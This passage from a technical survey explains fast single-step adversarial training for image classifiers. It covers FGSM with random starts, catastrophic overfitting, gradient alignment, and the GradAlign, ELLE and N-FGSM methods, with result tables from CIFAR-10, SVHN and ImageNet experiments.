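On the trained network, the attack worked better when it started with a random step than with a gradient step, so the gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction. Perturbations computed on this network were also weaker against other networks, fooling an undefended Inception v4 on 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from an undefended Inception v3. Training had therefore weakened the attack itself, as well as making the network more resistant to it.

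Adding a random step to training did not seem to help. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with their randomized attack, the network had more than 90% accuracy under that attack but only 18.0% under PGD-20.

### FGSM from a random starting point

Wong and colleagues returned to the idea because of a puzzling result from "free" adversarial training, which saves compute by using each gradient for both the attack and the weight update. Free training also takes FGSM steps, yet its networks withstand PGD. One difference is that it starts each attack from the previous perturbation. A perturbation made for one batch of images is unlikely to suit the next, so the researchers suspected that the benefit came simply from starting at a nonzero perturbation.

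Their version of FGSM training processes each batch as follows:

1. Draw a random starting change η for every pixel value, uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the displaced image, $x+\eta$.
3. Move each pixel value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip the total change to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Update the weights on the resulting image.

Steps 1 to 4 amount to

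$$\delta=\Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\eta+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big)\Big)$$

They compared several starting points and step sizes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using a PreAct ResNet-18. All the runs below used two general speed-ups: a learning rate that rose linearly to a peak and fell back to zero, which allows shorter training, and half-precision numbers for much of the arithmetic. Accuracy is in per cent, and the PGD test had 50 steps and ten restarts.

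| Training method | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start, step 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 | 7.9 |
| FGSM, start from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02 | 42.37 | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
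| The same, stopped early | 70.93 | 40.38 | 8.8 |
| Free training, each batch repeated eight times | 78.38 | 46.18 | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

Changing only the starting point raised robust accuracy from zero to 44.01%. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation worked almost as well as starting from a random one, which supports the idea that the gain comes from a non-zero start.

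Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training, but in their table, PGD-7 with the same speed-ups was 4.6 points more robust than the best FGSM run. That FGSM run did match the 45.80% published for an older PGD-7 network, which had a different architecture and faced a weaker test. The method also remains unreliable. In the 2026 benchmark by Pan and Yao, its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of more than five points over three runs.

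The robustness was real, at least where they could check it exactly. They trained small networks on MNIST at a bound of 0.3, then used integer programming to determine whether any perturbation within 0.1 could change each answer. The FGSM-trained network was provably correct on 96.8% of test images under any such perturbation, and the PGD-trained one on 96.7%. Gradient masking can't distort an exact check, but the check was too slow for larger networks or for the full bound of 0.3.

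### Where the time savings came from

One epoch of FGSM training takes about as much computation as two ordinary epochs, because each batch needs one gradient for the attack and another for the weight update. These require separate backward passes (computations that work back through the network from the loss), because the weight update uses the altered image, which exists only after the first pass. Free training gets both gradients from a single pass by saving the new perturbation for the next repeat of the same batch.

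The measured times fit this count closely. An epoch took 13.1 seconds with free training, 25.4 with FGSM and 104.9 with PGD-7, which needs eight backward passes per batch. Free training still took longer overall than FGSM because it needed more epochs. To reach 45% robust accuracy, FGSM took 15 epochs and 6.3 minutes, PGD-7 took 10 epochs and 17.5 minutes, and free training took 80 epochs and 17.4 minutes.

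Wong and colleagues contrasted their six minutes with the 80 hours that PGD training had previously taken. Most of that difference came from the speed-ups, a different network and far fewer epochs, rather than from using a single step. On their hardware, the original PGD-7 code took 4,966 minutes. Those changes made PGD-7 about 284 times faster, and replacing it with FGSM then made training another 2.8 times faster.

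On ImageNet at 2/255, FGSM with a random start reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 12 hours on four graphics cards. Free training reached 43.3% in 52 hours, or an estimated 39 hours with half-precision arithmetic.

### The spanning hypothesis

In the table, the zero start and the random start with a step of 16/255 both collapsed completely. Wong and colleagues suggested that both fail because their training examples cover too little of the permitted region. We can illustrate this with a pixel value that the gradient pushes upwards, measuring all changes in 255ths and setting the bound at 8.

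| Start | Step | Possible final change | Share of values changed by the full 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8 | 8 only | 100% |
| Random | 8 | 0 to 8 | 50% |
| Random | 10 | 2 to 8 | 62.5% |
| Random | 16 | 8 only | 100% |

A step of 16 reaches the upper limit of 8 even from the lowest starting point, −8, and clipping brings any higher result back to 8. Both collapsed settings therefore train only on full-sized changes. According to the hypothesis, the network becomes robust to those changes but remains vulnerable to smaller ones.

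Some evidence supported this. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the perturbations contained more intermediate values than they did for a robust network, where most values lay near the limits. The hypothesis could also explain why the earlier attempt by Tramèr and colleagues failed. Their attack moved each value by half the bound at random and then by half the bound along the gradient, so the total was always −ε, 0 or ε. On MNIST at 0.3, training with that attack gave an average robust accuracy of 34.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Starting from a uniform random point raised the average to 72.9%, and also taking a full-sized step raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation below one point.

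But the hypothesis doesn't fit the results for different step sizes well. The best setting, a step of 10/255, never produces a change smaller than 2/255, so its examples don't span the whole region either. Training collapsed at every step size above 11/255, although a step of 12/255 still leaves a quarter of the values between 4/255 and 8/255. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli later refuted the hypothesis by training robust networks on perturbations with only a few discrete values.

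### Stopping before the collapse

Wong and colleagues noticed that in every failed run, accuracy under PGD suddenly fell to zero, even on training images. They named this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it had caused earlier attempts at FGSM training to fail. The learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs also affected whether it happened.

Because the fall is so large, a small test can detect it. At the end of each epoch, they attacked one batch of training images with a five-step PGD attack from a single starting point. If accuracy on that batch suddenly dropped, they stopped training and kept the network from before the drop.

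With early stopping, the zero-start run reached 38.86% robust accuracy instead of 0.00%, and 71.14% clean accuracy. Both are well below the best random-start run's 46.06% and 83.81%, probably because training stopped too soon. Judging by the running times, the network had trained for about 19 of the planned 30 epochs, and its learning rate was still more than half its peak. It missed the final stage, when smaller updates usually improve accuracy.

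The check must also use a strong enough attack. When Pan tested a collapsed network with three PGD steps of 2/255, its measured accuracy rose to 86%, while PGD-10 still defeated it. Anyone checking with the three-step attack would have seen an improvement when the network collapsed.

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, independently described the same failure without calling it catastrophic overfitting. They divided the loss on the attacked images by the loss on the clean ones. During FGSM training on MNIST, this ratio rose at first, then fell below 1 after about 2,000 batches, which means the attack was making the images easier to classify. With multi-step training, the ratio rose and then levelled off. Computing the ratio doesn't require a PGD attack, so checking for a collapsed network this way takes little compute.

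As the ratio fell, the trained network's loss rose on a fixed set of adversarial images that they had made with a separate, undefended network. The trained network was therefore becoming more vulnerable to perturbations that they could no longer find using its own gradients. They treated this as overfitting and added dropout after every non-linear layer, starting with a high rate and reducing it during training.

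### Runs that collapse and recover

Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, found that a random start does not always prevent the collapse. They trained networks with Wong and colleagues' recipe and compared a run that ended with a robust network to one that ended in collapse. The successful run's robust accuracy looked steady when measured once per epoch. Measurements every ten batches over the last five epochs showed that it also dropped suddenly but recovered within a few batches.

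The recoveries become less reliable in longer runs. Li and colleagues trained 25 networks with different random seeds for a planned 100 epochs each, using the stepwise learning-rate schedule common in PGD training. All 25 collapsed before epoch 70.

They argued that random starts help because some of them still lead to useful attacks after the gradients have become misleading, and training on these attacks restores the network. To test whether recovery was enough, they removed the random start and switched to PGD training for a few batches whenever robust accuracy dropped. The network collapsed several times but recovered each time and stayed robust overall. A random start is therefore not essential if something else restores the network. Random starts may still do more than help the network recover, because adding them back made the collapses much rarer.

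Their full method keeps the random start and switches from FGSM to PGD when robust accuracy drops. Every 20 batches, they measure accuracy under PGD on a random validation batch. If it has fallen by more than ten percentage points since the last check, they train on PGD-10 examples for the next 20 batches, then return to FGSM. They also tried the method as a warm-up, using it for 70 epochs at 4/255 before fewer than ten epochs of PGD training at 8/255. The table shows their results for PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tested at 8/255 with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts.

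| Training method | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start, 30 epochs | 83.41 | 46.14 | 12.4 |
| FGSM with random start and PGD rescue | 83.54 | 48.43 | 28.3 |
| The rescue method as a warm-up, then PGD | 83.18 | 53.09 | 40.7 |
| PGD throughout | 83.43 | 51.74 | 166.5 |

The rescue made longer training safe, which raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points but left it 3.3 points below PGD training. The warm-up version had higher robust accuracy than PGD training in a quarter of the time, but part of its advantage came from using a smaller bound early in training. PGD training with the same change of bound reached 52.14%, which cuts the warm-up version's lead to about one point.

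Li and colleagues tested a network immediately after a recovery, before training had finished, because a network just trained on PGD examples might resist only PGD. Its accuracy was 39.4% under PGD with 50 steps, 41.1% under C&W and 38.7% under FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. The similar figures suggest that the recovery was not limited to PGD, and that a collapsed network differs from one that was never robust, since a few batches of PGD training would not make an ordinary network this resistant.

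### A collapse without FGSM

FGSM changes every pixel value by a fixed amount, which is a plausible cause of catastrophic overfitting. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested a different single-step attack based on DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters a network's prediction. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the image, estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary and moves the image just past it. It normally repeats this until the prediction changes, but they used only one step. The size of the perturbation depends on the estimated distance, so it varies from image to image.

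Training with one-step DeepFool also collapsed on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, though more slowly than with FGSM. With FGSM, accuracy under PGD-10 fell to zero within about one epoch, around epoch 13. With one-step DeepFool, it began to fall at about epoch 36 and reached zero at about epoch 65. Accuracy under the training attack rose in both cases. Training with one-step DeepFool did not collapse at 6/255. With a random start, it did not collapse even at 16/255, but robust accuracy was lower than it should have been.

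The attacks stopped working for different reasons. After the FGSM collapse, a step about a fifth of the usual length did the most damage, and the full step moved the image past the harmful region to a point that the network again classified correctly. After the DeepFool collapse, longer steps still did more harm than shorter ones, but the attack's steps had become too short. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli suggest that this shrinking slowed the collapse.

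Catastrophic overfitting can therefore occur without a fixed step size. Both attacks approximate the network as linear around a single point, and they fail when that approximation no longer holds in the rest of the permitted region.

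## The gradient alignment experiments

A one-dimensional example shows how a linear approximation can fail inside the permitted region. Let $t$ be the distance moved along the attack direction in units of ε, so that the original image is at $t = 0$ and the edge of the permitted region is at $t = 1$. Suppose the loss along this line is

$$\ell(t)=4t(1-t)$$

The slope at $t = 0$ is 4, so a linear approximation predicts a loss of 4 at the edge. FGSM steps straight to the edge, where the loss is actually 0. An attack that moves a quarter of the way at a time, measuring the slope again after each step, reaches a loss of 0.75 and then the maximum of 1 at $t = 0.5$, where the slope is zero and the attack stops. Training on the FGSM image doesn't reduce the high loss halfway along the line, because the loss at the edge is already 0.

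Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied when this kind of failure occurs in real networks and what causes it. They trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks at bounds up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN. They tested each network at its training bound, using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts on 1,000 random test images.

### How far a random start helps

Plain FGSM training worked on CIFAR-10 at bounds up to 6/255. The random start proposed by Wong and colleagues, with their recommended step of 1.25ε, extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Wong and colleagues had run their main CIFAR-10 comparison at 8/255, which lies in the narrow range where FGSM training needs the random start to work. On SVHN, training with a random start already collapsed at 8/255.

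Stopping before the collapse preserved some robustness, but less than PGD training achieved. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the random-start network reached 22.24% robust accuracy with early stopping, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10 training under the same stopping rule.

Adding a second gradient step also prevented collapse only at smaller perturbations. Two-step PGD training was stable at 8/255, but at 16/255 its robust accuracy averaged 9.92% over five runs with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs collapsed and others did not.

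### Training only on the corners

According to the spanning hypothesis, FGSM training collapses because all its examples lie at the corners of the permitted region, where every pixel value changes by the full bound. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD-10 as usual and then setting each pixel's change to −8/255 or +8/255, which put the PGD examples at the corners too.

Over five runs, this training gave 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training and 0.00% for FGSM without early stopping. Training perturbations therefore don't need to vary in size. PGD and FGSM can both end at a corner, but PGD reaches it using gradients from several points, while FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image.

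### The length of the perturbation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. Length here means the Euclidean length $\|\delta\|_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. FGSM changes all $d$ pixel values by ε, which gives a length of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, the longest the bound allows. For a random start and a step α between 0 and 2ε, they proved that

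$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2\ \le\ \sqrt d\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

The formula comes from averaging the squared change of one pixel value. Take a value that the gradient pushes upwards with α = 1.25ε:

1. The random start lies anywhere between −ε and ε with equal probability.
2. After the step and the clipping, the total change lies between 0.25ε and ε.
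3. For 62.5% of starts, clipping brings the change to exactly ε. These contribute 0.625ε² to the average square.
4. The other changes spread evenly between 0.25ε and ε and contribute 0.164ε².
5. The average square is 0.789ε², and its square root is 0.89ε.

The expected length is therefore at most about 0.89 of FGSM's. At a bound of 8/255, this equals the length of a perturbation that changes every value by about 7/255. With a step of 2ε, the formula gives FGSM's full length, and Wong and colleagues' random-start run with that step collapsed.

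Length matters because of what the linear approximation leaves out. For a smooth loss,

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+\langle\nabla_x\ell(x),\delta\rangle+\tfrac12\langle\delta,\nabla_x^2\ell(x)\,\delta\rangle$$

FGSM ignores the last term, which grows with the square of the perturbation's length. Shortening a perturbation to 0.89 of its length without changing its direction reduces this term by about a fifth. ReLU networks have kinks rather than smooth curvature, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured the error of the linear approximation directly. They took perturbations whose entries were all ±ε and set some entries to zero, which reduces the length but leaves the largest entry at ε in magnitude. The error depended strongly on the length in both an ordinary network and a PGD-trained one.

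If the length of the step matters, rather than its randomness, a shorter step without randomness should work equally well. With early stopping at 8/255, plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for FGSM with a random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step. In the one-dimensional example, shortening the step to 0.89 raises the loss that FGSM finds from 0 to 0.39. However, with a shorter step, the training examples never reach the outer part of the permitted region. At larger bounds, a network trained this way is less robust than a PGD-trained one.

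Later experiments showed that perturbation length can't be the whole explanation. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) added random noise of up to twice the bound to each image, took a full FGSM step from there and did not clip the result. These perturbations are roughly 1.5 times as long as FGSM's, yet training did not collapse at bounds where it collapsed with the usual random start. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also objected to the length explanation after getting similar results with their own noise method.

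The lemma also measures length from the original image, although a random-start attack computes its gradient at the displaced image. From that point, the typical step is about 0.95ε per pixel value when α = 1.25ε, so the random start shortens the relevant distance by only about 5%. The noise method of de Jorge and colleagues and plain FGSM both take a step of exactly ε from the point where they compute the gradient, but only plain FGSM collapses at 8/255. A shorter step helps at that bound, but noise must also help in another way.

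### Alignment during the collapse

Because FGSM relies on a constant gradient, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the gradient changes when an image moves to a random point in the permitted region. Their measure, gradient alignment, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y),\ \nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

where each entry of η is uniform between −ε and ε. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the one-dimensional example, the slope is positive in the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and negative in the second, so the average cosine over that interval is 0. Images have thousands of dimensions, where two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. An alignment near 0 therefore means that a little random noise changes the gradient's direction almost completely.

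In the ResNet-18 run, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to zero around epoch 23, and gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations also dropped, so the two attacks no longer moved images in similar directions. The gradients also became much larger. In similar runs, de Jorge and colleagues found that the average gradient length rose by several orders of magnitude after the collapse but stayed low in PGD training.

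Gradient alignment is high before training, at about 0.85 for ResNet-18 with its initial random weights. For one-layer convolutional networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that alignment at random initialization is at least 0.5 when there are enough filters and image patches, and close to 1 when the perturbation bound is small. A single step therefore works well at the start of FGSM training, but the network later loses this property.

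### A network with four filters

To find out what changes, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network small enough to inspect. It had one convolutional layer with four 3-by-3 filters, followed by a ReLU and a layer that computed the class scores. When they trained it with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, it collapsed around epoch 6 in the same way as ResNet-18. Catastrophic overfitting therefore does not require a deep network or a very large number of weights.

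After the collapse, one of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing a pixel with its neighbours. A simple Laplace filter multiplies the centre pixel by 4 and subtracts the four pixels next to it. On a patch of uniform colour, the output is 0, whatever the brightness. If an attack raises the centre by 10 levels and lowers the four neighbours by 10, the output becomes 80. Small changes that vary from pixel to pixel can therefore change the output a lot.

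This filter kept its direction for the rest of training, while its weights and the weights leading out of it grew until it dominated the predictions. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse.

The ReLU explains how noise in one filter can change the whole gradient. A patch contributes to the gradient only if the filter's output there is positive. For a network with one filter and equal outgoing weights, the alignment is

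$$\frac{n_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{clean}}\cdot n_{\text{noisy}}}}$$

where the three counts are the patches with a positive output in both images, in the clean image and in the noisy one. The Laplace filter's outputs were mostly negative on clean images, but noise made nearly half of them positive. Suppose 2 of 100 patches are positive on the clean image, and 50 are positive with noise, including the original 2. The alignment is then $2/\sqrt{2\cdot 50}=0.2$. For an ordinary filter with 50 positive patches in each image and 48 in common, it is 0.96.

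Niu and colleagues repeated the experiment and again found a Laplace filter after FGSM training. They found none when they trained with noise or with the penalty described below. In deep networks, however, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse.

### GradAlign

Because they could not simply remove a filter from a deep network, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty to the FGSM training loss that discourages misaligned gradients. They called it GradAlign:

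$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}),y\big)+\lambda\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y),\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

On CIFAR-10, the weight λ was 0.2 at 8/255 and 2 at 16/255. The penalty compares only the directions of the gradients, so it does not directly push the network towards small gradients.

GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower. The penalty contains gradients with respect to the pixels, so updating the weights requires differentiating those gradients again (double backpropagation). Niu and colleagues measured training time relative to ordinary training at about 2 for FGSM, 8 for GradAlign and 11 for PGD-10. By these figures, GradAlign takes only about a quarter less time than PGD-10.

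The table gives robust accuracy in per cent without early stopping, averaged over five runs. Each test used the training bound.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58 | 28.88 | 42.08 | 24.04 |
| PGD-2 | 48.43 | 9.92 | 47.28 | 14.30 |
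| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 47.76 | 29.80 | 47.02 | 31.26 |
| PGD-10 | 50.04 | 33.24 | 52.08 | 38.32 |

GradAlign prevented the collapse in every column, and at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy was 58.46%, close to the 60.28% of PGD-10 training. At 8/255, however, PGD-2 was more robust on both datasets. PGD-2 also takes less compute than GradAlign, since it needs only three gradients per batch, compared with two for FGSM. GradAlign's penalty is worth the extra compute only at bounds where PGD-2 becomes unreliable.

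The method does give some robustness at 16/255, but less than its accuracy under PGD suggests. Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 20.56%. Niu and colleagues trained a new network with the method and tested it on all 10,000 test images. It reached 27.00% under PGD and 18.56% under AutoAttack, while their PGD-10 network reached 32.86% and 25.48%. The gap between the two networks was therefore 5.86 percentage points under PGD and 6.92 under AutoAttack, the stronger attack.

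Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained with GradAlign at 24/255 and 32/255 to check whether the collapse would return at larger bounds, and it did not. At 24/255, clean accuracy was 41.80% and robust accuracy 17.07%, and at 32/255 they were 23.07% and 12.93%. Random guessing gives 10%, so the network trained at 32/255 had learned very little. Even without catastrophic overfitting, both accuracies still fall at large bounds in single-step training, much as they do in standard adversarial training.

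Other researchers found GradAlign less dependable. de Jorge and colleagues could not find a competitive setting for a Wide ResNet on SVHN at 6/255 or above, because at least some runs in each setting ended close to a constant classifier. In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried seven values of λ on CIFAR-10 at 26/255, and only λ = 1 avoided both catastrophic overfitting and constant predictions. With the default weights and a 200-epoch schedule, they saw GradAlign collapse at some bounds, including 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen no collapse at that bound in runs of up to 200 epochs, but they used a different learning-rate schedule.

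### Conflicting results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the random start seemed to do harm. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-50 with each method at three bounds. The last row comes from a separate experiment by de Jorge and colleagues. All figures are robust accuracy in per cent under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Experiment | Bound | FGSM | FGSM with random start | FGSM with GradAlign |
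|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 2/255 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 41.4 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 4/255 | 30.6 | 27.8 | 30.5 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 6/255 | 20.6 | 0.1 | 20.3 |
| de Jorge and colleagues | 6/255 | 0.08 | 16.49 | not tested |

On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so the success of random-start training at these bounds does not show that the random start prevented collapse. At 6/255, random-start training collapsed after about three epochs, while plain FGSM training did not. This is the opposite of the pattern on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It also conflicts with the length explanation, since the random start produces shorter perturbations.

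de Jorge and colleagues found the reverse at the same bound, with plain FGSM collapsing and the random start surviving. The likeliest explanation is that 6/255 is close to the limit for both methods, where the random seed or a small difference in the recipe can decide the outcome. Andriushchenko and Flammarion said that repeating the ImageNet runs with several seeds would take too much computation, so their result is weak evidence that a random start causes the collapse.

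### Linearity without double backpropagation

GradAlign's cost comes from comparing gradients, but the loss values alone can reveal whether a function is linear. On a straight line, the value at any point between two others is the weighted average of their values. Abad Rocamora and colleagues built a penalty on this property and called it ELLE, for Efficient Local Linearity Enforcement. For each image, it works as follows:

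1. Draw two random points, $x_a$ and $x_b$, from the permitted region around the image.
2. Draw a random number $s$ between 0 and 1, and form the point $x_c=(1-s)x_a+s\,x_b$ on the line between them.
3. Compute the loss at all three points.
4. Square the difference between the loss at $x_c$ and the weighted average of the other two:

$$E_{\text{lin}}=\Big|\ell(x_c)-(1-s)\,\ell(x_a)-s\,\ell(x_b)\Big|^2$$

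5. Multiply the result by a weight λ and add it to the FGSM training loss.

In the one-dimensional example, take the points $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ with $s = 0.5$. The loss is 0 at both points, so a straight line between them would give 0 in the middle. The actual loss there is 1, so the penalty is also 1.

For smooth functions, Abad Rocamora and colleagues proved that the difference inside the bars is approximately $-\tfrac{1}{2}s(1-s)$ times the second derivative along the line from $x_b$ to $x_a$. The second derivative in the example is −8, which gives $-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14\cdot(-8)=1$, as before. ELLE therefore penalizes curvature without computing second derivatives. It contains no pixel gradients, so updating the weights takes only ordinary backpropagation. Replacing GradAlign's gradients with standard finite differences would also avoid double backpropagation, but would take 6,146 loss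 evaluations per CIFAR-10 image, compared with three for ELLE.

In the 30-epoch runs, FGSM training took 5.06 minutes, ELLE 6.29 and GradAlign 15.89. ELLE needs more memory because the network processes three extra points for every training image.

An adaptive version, ELLE-A, applies the penalty only when the loss seems to be becoming less linear. The penalty's weight starts at zero and jumps to its maximum whenever $E_{\text{lin}}$ is more than two standard deviations above its average so far. Otherwise, the weight shrinks slightly at each step. Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced ELLE-A after noticing that early in training, ELLE kept $E_{\text{lin}}$ at a tenth of its value in an FGSM run that had not yet collapsed. The constant penalty was therefore enforcing more linearity than necessary at that stage.

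The table gives their AutoAttack accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and bound | ELLE | ELLE-A | GradAlign | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.78 | 44.32 | 44.66 | 46.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 18.28 | 18.03 | 17.46 | 24.77 |
| CIFAR-10, 26/255 | 11.71 | 12.25 | 10.00 | 14.42 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 20.01 | 21.04 | 13.67 | 22.05 |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 22.20 | 19.97 | 21.20 | 32.98 |

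ELLE was about as robust as GradAlign where GradAlign worked, but it was faster and more reliable. GradAlign's low average on CIFAR-100, for instance, has a standard deviation of 9.69 points, which is consistent with two successful runs and one collapse. ELLE also trained for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 18/255, 22/255 and 26/255 without catastrophic overfitting, although its robustness declined slowly through robust overfitting. Neither penalty closed the gap to PGD-10 at large bounds, and the gap reached ten points on SVHN at 12/255.

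The long runs matter because many methods only delay the collapse. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the term "delayed catastrophic overfitting" for cases where a method is stable at one bound or training length but collapses when either increases. So a single successful run at 8/255 for 30 epochs is weak evidence that a method prevents collapse.

ELLE still depends on its weight, λ. On CIFAR-10, Abad Rocamora and colleagues saw collapses with λ at 100 or 1,000 and recommend values between 4,000 and 20,000. *SORA* (2026), which introduces another single-step method, warns that too large a weight can cause numerical overflow and uses 1,000 for ELLE in all its experiments. Its comparisons may therefore understate how well ELLE prevents the collapse.

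### Is lost linearity a cause or a symptom?

Some researchers treat the loss of linearity as the cause. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) describes catastrophic overfitting as "intrinsically caused by the model's local non-linearity". *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also links the collapse to error in the linear approximation and derives a penalty from that error.

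The interventions support this view. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried two older penalties alongside FGSM training, one on the size of the gradient and one, called CURE, on how much the gradient changes between the original image and the FGSM image. Both prevented the collapse at 8/255. At 16/255, CURE still worked, with 25.38% robust accuracy, but the penalty on gradient size gave unstable results. Niu and colleagues compared adding noise to the training images with three other ways of varying them, Cutout, Mixup and CutMix. Noise raised gradient alignment and prevented the collapse, while the other three did neither.

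But the link between collapse and lost linearity is partly a matter of definition. If the loss were linear throughout the permitted region, FGSM would find the worst perturbation and PGD could do no better. A network that resists FGSM but not PGD must therefore have a non-linear loss, whatever the cause. For the same reason, any penalty that keeps the loss linear will prevent the collapse, even if the non-linearity is a by-product of some other change in the network. The four-filter experiment goes further by tracing the non-linearity to a particular filter, but it doesn't explain why training produced that filter.

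Experiments with a simple network in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) suggest that high linearity might be sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary. Low linearity need not cause a collapse because FGSM fails on a curved loss only if the loss turns back down before the edge of the permitted region. For example, a loss of $t^2$ is not linear, but its maximum between 0 and 1 is still at the edge, $t = 1$.

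Gradient alignment is also an imperfect measure of linearity. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues set GradAlign's weight to 8 at 26/255, the network ended up predicting a constant. A constant function is perfectly linear, so the penalty should have been close to 0, but it rose to 1. ELLE's error did go to 0 in the same runs. GradAlign's cosine ignores the size of the gradients, and when they have almost vanished, their directions carry little information. Low alignment alone therefore can't distinguish catastrophic overfitting from a network that has learned nothing.

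Linearity also does not make a network robust by itself. GradAlign without FGSM examples barely improved robustness. On SVHN at 12/255, ELLE without attacks reached 5.07% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 32.17% when combined with FGSM. The penalty keeps the single-step attack accurate, and training on that attack provides most of the robustness.

The remaining question is why training moves towards a non-linear solution. Tramèr and colleagues had pointed out earlier that a network can lower its single-step training loss by making the attack fail. This explains why training would favour such a solution, but not how the network reaches it. Several later accounts propose other origins. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that during the collapse, the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. Zhao and colleagues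 compare the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger instead of the object in the picture. In both accounts, the loss of linearity could be a consequence of what the network has learned.

To tell whether the drop in gradient alignment causes the drop in robustness or is a symptom of it, we need to know which comes first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found both drops within the same epoch, an interval too long to show their order. Pan measured at much shorter intervals and attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights that does not show up in the training loss.

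## Changing the attack: noise, step size and norm

GradAlign and ELLE add a penalty to the training loss. Other methods change the single-step attack instead, which usually takes less computation. But simply weakening the attack can also prevent catastrophic overfitting. Training on smaller perturbations generally raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, so a method that has both effects may only have weakened the attack. A better attack should raise robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy.

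### Noise beyond the bound

In FGSM with a random start, the noise and the gradient step share one budget, because clipping limits their sum to the bound. de Jorge and colleagues separated the two in a method they called Noise-FGSM, or N-FGSM. They treat the noise as data augmentation, like the random shifts and flips in ordinary training, and then attack the noisy image as if it were the original. The formula is the random-start one without the clipping operator Π and with a wider range of noise:

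$$\delta=\eta+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\eta,y)\big),\qquad \eta\ \text{uniform between}\ -k\ \text{and}\ k$$

By default, k is 2ε and α is ε, whereas the random-start rule keeps the noise within ε.

The table uses a pixel with a value of 100, a gradient that pushes it upwards, and a bound of 8. The random-start rule uses the step of 10 that Wong and colleagues recommended, and N-FGSM uses a step of 8. The last column shows how much the gradient step changes the pixel's final value, compared with the same noise and clipping alone.

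| Rule | Noise | Value after the step | Final value | Effect of the gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | +6 | 116 | 108 | 2 |
| Random start | −5 | 105 | 105 | 10 |
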